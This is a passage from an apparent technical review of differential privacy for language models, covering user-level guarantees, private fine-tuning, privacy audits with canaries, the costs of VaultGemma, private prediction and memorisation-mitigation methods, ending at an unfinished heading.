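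*It's My Data Too* therefore assigns each email to the sender and all the recipients. Its guarantee compares two datasets in which the text of every email that one person sent or received may be completely different. Training must be almost equally likely to produce any given model from either dataset. The guarantee does not hide who wrote to whom, because the list of senders and recipients is the same in both datasets. A stronger definition would also hide this, but current algorithms for it would be too slow even for modest language models.

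To meet this guarantee, the developer must choose a set of emails in which nobody appears more than k times. This is easy if each email has one owner. When emails have several owners, computers cannot in general find the largest such set efficiently. The researchers instead sorted the emails by number of owners, went through the list once, and kept each email unless one of its owners had already reached the limit.

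The rule was tested on the abstracts of about 1.7 million scientific papers, with authors treated as owners. It kept 370,019 abstracts with a limit of two papers per author and 475,831 with a limit of three. A much slower method that finds the best possible set kept only about 1.3% more, so even the best set leaves out more than 70% of the papers.

The rule also favours papers with few authors. A small model did better when the researchers ignored the limit and trained it on a random set of the same size with the same noise. The difference was about as large as the effect of dividing epsilon by 1.4. Results improved when the rule could include some abstracts more than once, with every use still counted towards the limit, because a larger dataset needs less noise.

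*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that handles the size of the problem by running on many computers at once. Each owner proposes records, and the algorithm keeps a record only if all its owners agree, so no owner exceeds the limit.

Neither method solves the problem of deciding whose data a page on the open web contains. Emails and scientific papers list the people involved, but an ordinary web page does not. If fifty pages by fifty authors give a man's home address, user-level DP for the authors does not protect his address. To protect it, the developer would have to recognise that all fifty pages are about him and assign them to him.

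### Limiting how often each secret is used

A developer who knows which information is sensitive can limit how often training uses each piece of it. Ganesh and colleagues do this in *Hush!*, which caps the chance that an attacker reconstructs each secret on a developer's list. The method gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, making the total weight as large as possible while limiting the combined weight of the records that contain each secret. More sensitive secrets have lower limits. During training, a record's chance of entering a batch is proportional to its weight. The developer then calculates how much noise will keep the chance of reconstructing each secret below its cap. Without the weights, the most frequently repeated secret would set the noise level for the whole dataset.

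They tested the method on the same collection of scientific abstracts, with a small model that predicts missing words. Companies won't publish their real secrets, so they used 100,000 uncommon words as stand-ins, each of which occurs in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They assumed an attacker had a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of guessing each word before training, and allowed that chance to rise to between 0.02% and 0.1% afterward. Compared with training on all the abstracts, weighting reduced the necessary noise by a factor of about eight and lowered the model's error on new text by about 7.5%. Leaving out records did little harm by comparison, raising the error by only about 0.04 when no noise was added.

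The researchers made the comparison in favourable conditions. They dropped all abstracts that contained no secrets and calculated the noise as if the dataset and the batches were ten times larger, to imitate a bigger training run. They also had trouble calculating the guarantee for so many copies, because for groups of about 100 records standard software gave probabilities that added up to 20,000 or more instead of 1. They had to use a looser bound, so their method probably adds more noise than it needs.

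The approach gives a developer direct control over repetition, because the limit applies wherever the secret occurs, whoever wrote the text and however they worded it. But it protects only secrets that the developer has found. In a company's code, the links between files and the history of who edited them may help show where a secret has spread. For general text, the usual tool is software that tags names, addresses and other personal details. Lukas and colleagues report that on medical records, such software recognised 97% of names but only 80% of the numbers that identify care units. They add that no publicly available tagger recognises descriptions of someone's appearance, which can also identify a person.

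## Does private fine-tuning protect the records it uses, and those learned earlier?

Developers who train language models under differential privacy (DP) usually take a model already pretrained on web text without DP and fine-tune it with DP-SGD on a smaller private collection, such as a hospital's notes or a company's emails. Google DeepMind's VaultGemma, which was trained with DP from random weights, is a rare exception. The epsilon reported for a fine-tuned model covers only the private collection.

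### Which records the epsilon covers

Call the pretrained weights θ₀, and let M(D, θ₀) be the result of fine-tuning from those weights on a private dataset D. The guarantee compares two private datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record:

Pr(M(D, θ₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′, θ₀) ∈ S) + δ

The same pretrained parameters θ₀ appear on both sides of the inequality. If the pretrained model already completes a stranger's email signature, the fine-tuned model will probably complete it too, whichever private dataset it trains on. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and the inequality holds however small epsilon is.

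In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Google engineers Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) present the software library used to train VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data. They address the same narrower threat, the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset.

The noise added during fine-tuning does not erase much of what a model memorised in pretraining. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, using Pythia 1B, an open model trained on the Pile, and 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorised. After DP fine-tuning on other data, Pythia 1B often still reproduced more than 460 of the passages. The exception was prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra vectors placed in front of its internal representation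 of the text. At an epsilon of 0.1, it reduced the count to about 430, but it also left the model worse at predicting the new data than before fine-tuning, so the drop may be a side effect of general damage.

When the pretrained model is public, even a large reduction in extraction from the fine-tuned version would not help the people in the pretraining data, because an attacker can query the original model instead.

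Fine-tuning VaultGemma on unrelated text, with or without DP, is post-processing for the pretraining records, so their epsilon of 2 still holds. If a sequence is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data and both stages use DP, its two epsilons add up. If the fine-tuning stage does not use DP, the sequence loses its protection.

### Whether to call such a model private

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question whether developers should regard training on scraped web pages as compatible with DP. A web page may contain a person's address without their knowledge, and a company could mislead that person by calling its model private because the fine-tuning had a small epsilon. Tramèr et al. warn that this labelling could cause harm and weaken public trust in DP.

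They also doubt the practical benefits. Researchers usually measure private fine-tuning on standard benchmarks, but sensitive text such as medical notes may be poorly represented on the web, so pretraining on web text may help less with it than the benchmarks suggest. Pretraining also helps most in the largest models, which people cannot run on their own devices. Using them means sending private data to a company that can run them, which could reduce privacy overall.

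The usual argument for public pretraining is that private training works much less well without it. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers have privately fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2 with only modest losses in quality, and cites work on cases where good results require public pretraining. VaultGemma also supports the argument, since it was pretrained with differential privacy and is only about as capable as GPT-2.

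This is a good reason to pretrain on public data, but it does not justify calling that data protected. A developer can accept both arguments by naming the dataset that the epsilon covers and stating that pretraining had no guarantee. Otherwise, a patient whose details appear in a hospital model's output cannot tell whether they came from the hospital's notes or from the web text used in pretraining. For this reason, Marek and colleagues propose auditing each stage separately, and also auditing records that may have been in both.

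### Private data that resembles the pretraining text

Pretraining might also weaken the protection of the fine-tuning records themselves. Marek and colleagues compared private data that resembles the Pile with private data that does not. The similar data came from the Pile's own books, code and Enron emails, including some books that the model had already seen in pretraining. The dissimilar data were German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues with summaries. Each record was a chunk of 256 tokens.

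One study fine-tuned Pythia 1B in four ways: training all its weights, training only its last layer, LoRA and prefix tuning. It then ran a membership inference attack that compares the model's loss on a record with a reference model's loss on the same record. In the strongest version, the attacker trains the reference model in the same way, on a different part of the same dataset.

The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without DP, the average AUC was 1.00 for similar data and 0.98 for dissimilar data.

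| Fine-tuning method | Similar data, epsilon 8 | Similar data, epsilon 0.1 | Dissimilar data, epsilon 8 | Dissimilar data, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that records are at greater risk when they resemble the pretraining text. The averages at an epsilon of 8 support this, but the gap comes from prefix tuning. Without prefix tuning, the averages are 0.74 for similar data and 0.76 for dissimilar data. The evidence from other models is somewhat stronger, with gaps of 0.07 for Pythia 410M and 0.10 for Pythia 160M. Books in the pretraining data leaked no more than books outside it.

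Some scores at an epsilon of 0.1 are higher than leakage could produce under a valid guarantee. Swapping a training record with an outside record changes the dataset by two records, so the odds that an attack ranks the pair correctly are at most e^(2ε). At an epsilon of 0.1, this caps the AUC at about 0.55, but some scores are above 0.7. The reference model may have memorised the comparison records, or the training program may have given a weaker guarantee than stated. Whatever the cause, it may also have inflated the scores at an epsilon of 8, where the guarantee allows an AUC of almost 1.

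The attack did far worse with a weaker reference model. With the original Pythia 1B as the reference, the averages at an epsilon of 8 fell to 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for dissimilar data. Anyone can download Pythia, but training the stronger reference model also requires text from the same source as the private data.

Marek and colleagues recommend an epsilon below 0.1 for practical protection, but fine-tuning at 0.1 taught their model nothing useful about the chat dialogues. Its average loss on new dialogues was 2.76 afterwards, compared with 2.75 before fine-tuning, 2.46 at an epsilon of 8 and 2.31 without DP. The runs used batches of at most 64 records, and larger batches would probably have helped.

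They also tested extraction with canaries, adding ten chosen tokens to the front of 1% of the fine-tuning records. They measured exposure by comparing each canary with 256 others that the model had not seen, so the highest possible score is 8. Chance alone gives an average score of about 1.4.

| Fine-tuning data | No DP | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the Pile | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Dissimilar | 4.5 | 1.7 |

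These averages over all four methods and four kinds of canary are close to chance at an epsilon of 8. They fit the experiments by Noor and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, who extracted no planted secrets from models fine-tuned with DP. However, they do not support the conclusion by Marek and colleagues that private records remain significantly vulnerable to extraction at that epsilon.

In a few cases, leakage was higher at an epsilon of 0.1 than at 8. For example, when all the weights were trained on computer code, one kind of canary reached an exposure of 4.5 at 0.1, compared with 1.7 at 8. Marek and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and number of passes separately for each epsilon, and those choices can greatly affect leakage.

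### Models with the same epsilon that leak different amounts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, measured how much training settings affect leakage when epsilon is fixed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with LoRA on questions and answers about 180 invented authors, and treated each author's genre as a secret. For each dataset and epsilon, they tried 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep epsilon the same. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in quality, which excluded models that leaked little because they had barely changed.

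They then asked each model for the genres of 52 invented authors, all of which the models trained without DP had always reproduced. At an epsilon of 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others named few. The original model, which had never seen the invented authors, was right for 13.5%. Changing the settings affected the result much more than repeating a run with different random choices.

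Both outcomes are within the guarantee, because epsilon limits leakage but does not predict how much will occur. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 3,000. Even if a genre appeared in only one record, the guarantee would allow an attacker who could guess it 13.5% of the time beforehand to be right more than 99.9% of the time afterwards. But on average, about four of an author's 20 records mentioned the genre, and the dataset behind the 80% result contained each record in four wordings. That makes about 15 records per secret, and under the group privacy rule their combined epsilon is nearly 120. For the extraction bound to keep the chance of a correct answer below 20%, the epsilon for each record would have to be about 0.03.

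This also explains why Hu and colleagues could recover so many secrets at an epsilon of 8 when other researchers recovered none at similar values. Noor and colleagues planted email addresses and telephone numbers, which a model must reproduce exactly. The secrets in Hu and colleagues' study were genres of one or two words, the 52 authors shared 30 of them, and the attacker only had to ask an ordinary question.

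Training settings can change how much a model leaks without changing its stated epsilon. The learning rate is not part of the epsilon calculation, because multiplying a noised gradient by a number is post-processing. With a learning rate of zero, the model would never change and would leak nothing about the private records, but its stated epsilon would be the same. Batch size and number of steps are part of the calculation, and the trainer compensates for them by changing the noise. This keeps the upper bound on leakage the same, but the actual leakage can still vary.

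Hu and colleagues fitted a regression to their results and found that raising the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps increased memorisation. The learning rate had the largest effect and batch size the smallest. For a fixed amount of computation, larger batches with fewer steps leaked less. These findings conflict with the standard advice for getting a good model at a given epsilon, which is to use large batches, many steps and a high learning rate. Hu and colleagues used their findings to design a procedure for choosing among models of acceptable quality, and it picked models that leaked less than the best-performing ones did.

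Variation also increased with model size, dataset size and epsilon. The pattern held for GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 33,508 Enron emails, where the secrets were strings such as telephone numbers and email signatures. Each string occurred in 24 to 925 emails, so a guarantee for single emails gave it little formal protection.

Hu and colleagues caution regulators against basing a general epsilon standard on tests of one model. If an agency found little leakage from a model with an epsilon of 8 and adopted 8 as its standard, another model could meet that standard, or even have a smaller epsilon, and leak far more. The agency would need to test each model, or set epsilon using the extraction bound for the secrets it wants to protect. The true epsilons in the experiments are probably larger than reported, because Hu and colleagues trained on shuffled batches but calculated epsilon for random sampling.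 They acknowledge this mismatch, which affected all the models they compared.

### Estimating epsilon from below

One possible explanation is that models with the same stated epsilon have different true epsilons. The true epsilon is the smallest value for which the guarantee holds at a given delta. A privacy accountant gives an upper bound on it, and a privacy audit gives a lower bound.

Let TPR be the share of cases in which an attack correctly flags a canary that was in the training data, and FPR the share in which it wrongly flags one that was not. The definition of DP implies

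ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies the formula to correct and incorrect "absent" verdicts, and uses the higher result. An auditor estimates the rates from a limited number of trials, so the careful procedure replaces TPR with a high-confidence lower bound and FPR with a high-confidence upper bound.

This means an auditor must train many models to confirm a high epsilon. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies every model correctly. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit shows only that epsilon is at least about 5.8. Confirming a true epsilon of 8 would take around 9,000 models of each kind, which is impractical for language models.

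Newer audits therefore plant many canaries in a single training run. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The auditor creates a large set of canaries and randomly chooses half of them.
2. The trainer adds the chosen half to the data and trains one model.
3. The auditor sorts all the canaries by the model's loss on them.
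4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the lowest loss were in the data and those with the highest loss were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and finds the largest epsilon that is too small to explain them.

With a delta of zero, an attacker can guess correctly about each canary with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if they know the right answers for the others. The attacker is therefore no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than if each guess were an independent coin flip that came up correct with that maximum probability. With 95% confidence, epsilon is at least about 1.6 if 90 of 100 guesses are right, and at least about 3.5 if all 100 are.

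The result also depends on the canaries. Boglioni and colleagues used an optimisation method to design images that a trained classifier would reveal more clearly, which more than doubled the lower limit in some cases. But results for small epsilons remain poor. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compared four kinds of canary on image classifiers, and all of them gave lower limits close to zero at an epsilon of 1. Results also varied widely between runs.

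### How close audits of language models come to the ceiling

Audits give the highest lower limits on epsilon when the auditor sees every noisy gradient. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audited an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 8 and obtained a lower limit of about 6.7 from one training run. Two earlier methods gave 4.7 and 3.3 in the same setting. Those methods reduce each canary's result to a yes-or-no guess, whereas the new one uses the full distribution of the scores. Some of the gap between the lower limit and the proven epsilon in earlier audits was therefore due to weak statistics.

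Audits of fine-tuned language models, where the attacker sees only the final model, find lower limits on epsilon that are much further below the proven values. When Steinke and colleagues audited Gemma 2, the lower limit was about 2 whether the proven epsilon was 8 or 26. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the Enron emails, with proven epsilons of 4 and 8. The lower limits were mostly above 1 when all the weights were trained, but some were below 1 with LoRA.

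| Audit | What the auditor sees | Proven epsilon | Audited lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, Agrawal and colleagues | Every noisy gradient | 8 | About 6.7 |
| Gemma 2, Steinke and colleagues | Final model | 8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2, Hu and colleagues | Final model | 4 and 8 | Mostly above 1 (all weights trained) |

The true epsilon of these language models could be anywhere between the lower and upper limits. Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer can choose to hide the intermediate models. Hiding them probably explains part of the gap between the limits, and weak canaries may explain the rest. A better audit can only raise the lower limit, so a low result today does not rule out a higher one later.

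Researchers are still working out what makes a good canary for a language model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generate canaries by asking the pretrained model to write text like the private data, with the randomness turned up. These canaries are unusual enough to detect but ordinary enough for LoRA, which may be unable to learn strings that are too strange. Since the canaries contain nothing private, an auditor can plant each one several times to test how well repeated records are protected. In their tests with Gemma 3 12B and the Enron emails, the best canaries for reconstruction were less random than the best ones for membership inference. An auditor who optimises canaries for membership inference alone may therefore underestimate extraction. Their main results are for models trained without DP and so do not narrow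 the gap for private ones.

Hu and colleagues checked whether audits could explain why some of their models leaked more than others. The audits' lower limits on epsilon varied between models with the same stated epsilon, but they were almost uncorrelated with how much the models had memorised (−0.13) and much more strongly correlated with the models' general quality (0.71 in absolute value). The audit compared losses, and a model's loss on a canary depends on how well it has learned in general as well as on whether it can reproduce a secret. Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the audit was too weak to measure the true epsilon or the true epsilon does not determine how much a model memorises.

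An audit is more reliable as a test for errors. If it finds a lower limit above the proven epsilon, the training program does not provide the guarantee its developer claims. A lower limit of 2 with a proven epsilon of 8 shows no such error, but it leaves a wide range of possible risk for short secrets. If the true epsilon were 2.1, an attacker's chance of extracting a random four-digit code from one record would be at most about 0.08%, while an epsilon of 8 allows up to about 30%.

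## What does the protection cost, and would noise elsewhere do better?

VaultGemma performs roughly like a language model from 2019. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Blind guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest next event) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
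| ARC-E (easier school science) | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | about 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (open factual questions) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 scored higher than VaultGemma on every test, by 3 to 29 points. VaultGemma's ARC-C score was barely above chance, and always answering "yes" on BoolQ would score about 62. GPT-2 was well ahead of VaultGemma on HellaSwag and ARC-C, VaultGemma was ahead on TriviaQA, and their other scores were close. GPT-2 even beat Gemma 3 on ARC-C, which suggests its scores come from a different test set-up, so the GPT-2 column is only a rough guide.

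Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older training recipe, not from privacy. VaultGemma also accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input, or about 800 English words. Google DeepMind chose short sequences to free up computation for larger batches.

The training run was also very large for such a small model. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes. That takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), not counting the extra work of clipping each sequence's gradient. With ordinary training, the same computation would train a model with about 50 billion parameters, under the well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

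### Why private training needs enormous batches

At each step of DP-SGD, the noise on each parameter has standard deviation σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping length and B is the batch size. A larger batch makes each record more likely to be used in a step, so σ has to rise to keep epsilon the same. But while the batch is a tiny fraction of the dataset, σ rises much more slowly than B, so a larger batch reduces the noise.

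More computing power, used for larger batches, would have helped VaultGemma far more than a weaker privacy guarantee or more text. If its dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, then by a rough calculation, doubling the batch would cut the noise on each parameter by almost half, even though σ would rise from 0.61 to about 0.66. With the batch unchanged, doubling epsilon to 4 would cut the noise by only about 14%, and doubling the dataset would cut it by about 6%.

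The benefit of larger batches runs out eventually. McKenna and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at roughly

B ≈ N · √(ε/T)

where N is the number of records and T is the number of steps. For VaultGemma this is about 57 million sequences, over 100 times its actual batch. For a hospital with a million notes, an epsilon of 2 and 16,000 steps, it is only about 11,000 notes. Beyond that point, the hospital needs more notes or a higher epsilon, because extra computation does little. In one of McKenna and colleagues' examples, with 100 million records and an epsilon of 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

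These results come from scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the resources spent on training it. The researchers trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels and with no noise. They used batches of only 1,024 records, then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of epsilon, dataset size and larger batch would produce each noise level. This shortcut assumes that the noise per parameter matters but the batch size itself does not. It seems to hold well enough in practice, since Google DeepMind refitted the laws for Gemma and predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

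The best model under DP is much smaller than the best model without it. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters under DP and about 10 billion otherwise. This is partly because every added parameter adds noise, while the clipped gradient keeps the same maximum length. A smaller model also leaves more computation for large batches. Developers who ignore this difference waste a lot of computation. When McKenna and colleagues followed the usual recipe for training without DP on 10 million records, the model did very badly at most values of epsilon. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of their three baselines with a fifth of the computation.

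Training with noise differs from ordinary training even when epsilon is too large to give meaningful protection. At an epsilon of 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at an epsilon of 1 than like the ratio without noise.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well at an epsilon of about 10 could take 10²³ operations and data from a billion people, assuming one record per person. VaultGemma reached an epsilon of 2 with a similar amount of computation because its guarantee applies to sequences rather than people, and its training data contains many more sequences.

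Before VaultGemma, the largest models trained from scratch with DP had hundreds of millions of parameters. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it said the model was, to its knowledge, the largest open one trained this way. No larger one seems to have appeared since. In a June 2026 talk, Sinha and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their evidence that DP works at production scale.

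A developer can reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by protecting only part of the text. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, describe selective DP, in which a rule marks the sensitive parts of each record. The developer then uses DP-SGD for those parts and ordinary training for the rest. Writing such a rule for a large dataset takes substantial resources, and the guarantee does not cover anything the rule misses.

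### Noise on the training text

The simplest way to put noise on text is to extend the coin-flip survey to words. A program keeps each word with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random word from the vocabulary. With V words in the vocabulary and an epsilon of ε per word, the chance of keeping a word is

e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, keeping half the words in a text requires an epsilon of about 10.8 per word. The epsilons add up along the text, so a 50-word passage has a total of about 540. To get a total of 2, the program would have to use 0.04 per word, and it would keep about one word in 48,000, so the result would be a random list of words.

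More refined methods choose replacements with similar meanings. SANTEXT, one of the methods in Saha and Sinha's review, treats the whole document as sensitive and rewrites it this way. The text stays more readable, but the guarantee weakens as the difference in meaning grows. The rewritten text may hide which cancer treatment the original mentioned, but a reader can still easily tell that it was a cancer treatment and not a holiday.

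Suppose a program keeps half the words in a text and replaces the rest. A 50-word passage that occurs once has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of surviving intact, so a model trained on the rewritten text could hardly reproduce it. But a single word, such as a surname or a diagnosis, survives half the time. Repetition also removes most of the protection. If fifty copies of the passage each get fresh noise, the original word appears about 25 times at each position, and hardly any other word appears even twice, so a model trained on all fifty copies can learn the original wording.

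Noise on the text does have one advantage over noise on the parameters. Under local DP, each person adds noise before sending anything, so even the company that collects the data never sees the original. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list several uses of local DP, including Google's collection of usage statistics from Chrome and Apple's study of which emoji people use.

These are simple statistics from huge numbers of people because the method is inefficient. In the coin-flip survey with a million respondents, 30% of whom have the trait, the estimated number of people with the trait has a standard error of about 1,000. If a trusted organisation counted the true answers and added noise once, with the same epsilon, the standard error would be about 1.3. A language model needs to learn far more than one count, so the loss of accuracy would be much more serious.

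A developer can also release synthetic text. The developer usually fine-tunes a generator on the private text with DP-SGD and has it write new documents. The generator's guarantee covers any number of these documents, and any model trained on them, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. The noise still enters through the generator's gradients, so rare and repeated records have the same protection as under private fine-tuning. The developer can then train a much larger model on the synthetic text with ordinary software. People can also read and check the text, which they cannot do with model weights. But the larger model can learn about the private data only what the generator learned and wrote down.

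Measurements of leakage from these methods are scarce, and Saha and Sinha compare the methods by their general benefits and drawbacks. The closest evidence on synthetic text is a 2023 experiment by Lukas and colleagues, who generated text from their fine-tuned models that is in effect a synthetic dataset. Even with DP, that text contained a few per cent of the personal details in the training data. A secret in synthetic text is also easier to find than one in a model's weights, because a reader does not need to guess the right prompt.

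### Noise on the model's answers

Some companies never release their models' weights and only let people send prompts. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani argue that in this case DP-SGD defends against a stronger attacker than the company faces, and that protecting the model's answers, a strategy known as private prediction, would be enough.

Existing methods of this kind work less well for long texts, because every token reveals a little more about the private data. PMixED, for example, fine-tunes several models on separate parts of the private data and moves their predictions towards those of a public model. Its standard DP guarantee covers a fixed number of tokens. To provide more tokens under the same guarantee, the company has to keep each prediction closer to the public model's, so the private data contributes less.

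In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani proposed a method that adds noise only where models disagree:

1. The developer takes a collection of private records and forms 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them.
2. The developer fine-tunes one small adapter on each subset, starting from a public model, and secretly picks one subset at random as the real one.
3. For each new token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and every adapter votes for one.
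4. The program adds noise to the vote of the real subset's adapter. The more the adapters disagree, the more noise it adds, and if they all agree, it adds none.
5. The program outputs the candidate with the highest noisy score, then updates its estimate of what an attacker could have learned about the secret choice.

The guarantee limits mutual information, which measures how much the answers reveal, on average, about which subset is the real one. With at most b units per token and T tokens, an attacker can correctly say whether a given record was in the real subset with probability at most

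1/2 + √(bT/2)

At the strictest setting tested, b is 2⁻³², so after a million tokens the limit is 51.08%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

A test of the method used GPT-2's smallest version, 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 canaries. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 43.9%. The private method reached 42.4%, which is about 74% of the gain. Most of the shortfall came from training each adapter on only half the data. The noise reduced accuracy only a little because all 128 adapters made the same prediction for about 83% of tokens.

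The comparison with PMixED set the same limit on membership inference for both methods. The new method kept 98% of the gain its adapters could provide without noise, whether it produced a hundred tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% at a hundred tokens and no more than 3% at a million, where it answered most queries with the public model alone. The test put PMixED at a disadvantage because PMixED needs to divide the data into separate parts. Its developers used 80 models on a much larger dataset, while this test allowed at most 32.

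However, PMixED's guarantee covers the worst case for every record, while the new one is an average over the random choice of subset and assumes that the attacker already knows the text of every record. The new guarantee hides which records the real adapter used, but not their contents.

The researchers' own test shows that this is a serious weakness against extraction. They forced the 64 adapters whose subsets contained a canary to vote for it. With enough noise, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real subset contained the canary, but the program output the canary about half the time either way. When the adapters were not forced, none voted for a canary, even one planted 64 times, so the danger may be small for brief fine-tuning runs like these. The method also blocks any token outside the public model's 200 candidates, which rules out very strange strings but probably not telephone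 numbers, since digits are likely candidates wherever a number is expected.

The problem is worse when a secret appears in several records. If it appears in five, probably only about four of the 128 subsets lack it, and if it appears in ten, every subset probably contains it. If every adapter then memorised the secret, the vote would be unanimous and the program would add no noise.

Producing each token also takes about five times as long, because all 128 adapters have to run. The company has to keep the adapters secret, since nothing protects the records from someone who obtains the adapters. Once the company uses up its information budget, the program can only give the public model's answers.

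### Methods without a guarantee

Many developers try to reduce memorisation without adding calibrated noise. These methods are usually cheaper, and some work well in tests.

A developer who is fine-tuning a model can reduce memorisation by training fewer weights. Bossy and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that LoRA reduced memorisation of clinical notes by up to ten times compared with training all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. The benefit was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B, a model of the same size. Repeated notes still leaked the most.

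Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training error, so the model isn't trained to predict them in that passage. If training skips every fourth token, the model has to predict about 12 tokens of a 50-token continuation from general language patterns. With an even chance of getting each one right, it would get all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts. It could still produce a near-copy, because it has learned the other 38 tokens. Training also has to skip the same tokens in every copy of the passage, or the model can learn the missing ones from another copy. Bossy and colleagues report that combining Goldfish loss with LoRA reduced memorisation further without hurting performance.

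Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 methods, mostly on tiny models that were quick to train. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer model on Wikipedia with unusual passages planted in it. Some were ordinary passages with a few tokens altered, and others contained a trigger followed by the same token repeated to the end. The table gives the share of planted passages that the model reproduced and its perplexity, which measures error on new text (lower is better).

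| Method | Altered passages | Trigger passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% (perplexity 56.9) | 100% (63.2) |
| Skipping examples that are hard to predict | 12.9% (57.3) | 13.6% (56.9) |
| Switching off selected neurons | 0% (57.3) | 100% (63.0) |
| Switching off selected weights (BalancedSubnet) | 0% (57.2) | 0% (71.9) |
| Further training on all the other data | 0% (51.7) | 0% (57.6) |

Skipping difficult examples hardly affected the altered passages. Switching off neurons removed those passages completely but did not affect the triggers, which fits Che and colleagues' finding that a secret behind a trigger can survive deletion. BalancedSubnet searches for weights that matter for reproducing the unwanted passages but not for other text, and sets them to zero. It removed both the altered passages and the triggers, though removing the triggers raised the model's error by about 14%. Further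 training worked best, but for the altered passages it took an hour, while BalancedSubnet took a minute and a half.

BalancedSubnet needs a list of the passages to remove, so it cannot help with a secret that the developer has not found. Unlearning methods that train a model to make a specific passage less likely have the same limitation. Saha and Sinha add that removing some data can expose a different record that was previously safe from membership inference.

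*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) describes a method that does not need such a list. It inserts a new layer just before the point where an already trained model chooses its next token, and trains only that layer. The layer compresses the information that reaches this last step, which is meant to remove exact wording while keeping general knowledge.

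The number of passages from *Animal Farm* that Llama 3.1 8B would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.001 fell from 1,506 to 106. For *The Fellowship of the Ring* the count fell from 1,454 to 48, but for *Crime and Punishment* only from 1,432 to 957, perhaps because free copies of that novel are common on the web. Adding an ordinary layer, without compression, reduced the *Animal Farm* count to 502, which means that much of the improvement came from disturbing the model's output rather than from the compression itself.

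Judging by the sensitivity tests, these counts are for continuations of only 20 tokens. For one *Harry Potter* book, the count fell from 320 to 163 at that length and from 15 to 1 at 50 tokens.

The extra layer made Llama about 10% slower and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.0 to 59.8. Qwen3 8B lost almost nothing on the same test. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that the layer reduced extraction without removing the text from the weights. Anyone who has the weights can take the layer out, so the method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers but does little for an open model.

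### The options side by side

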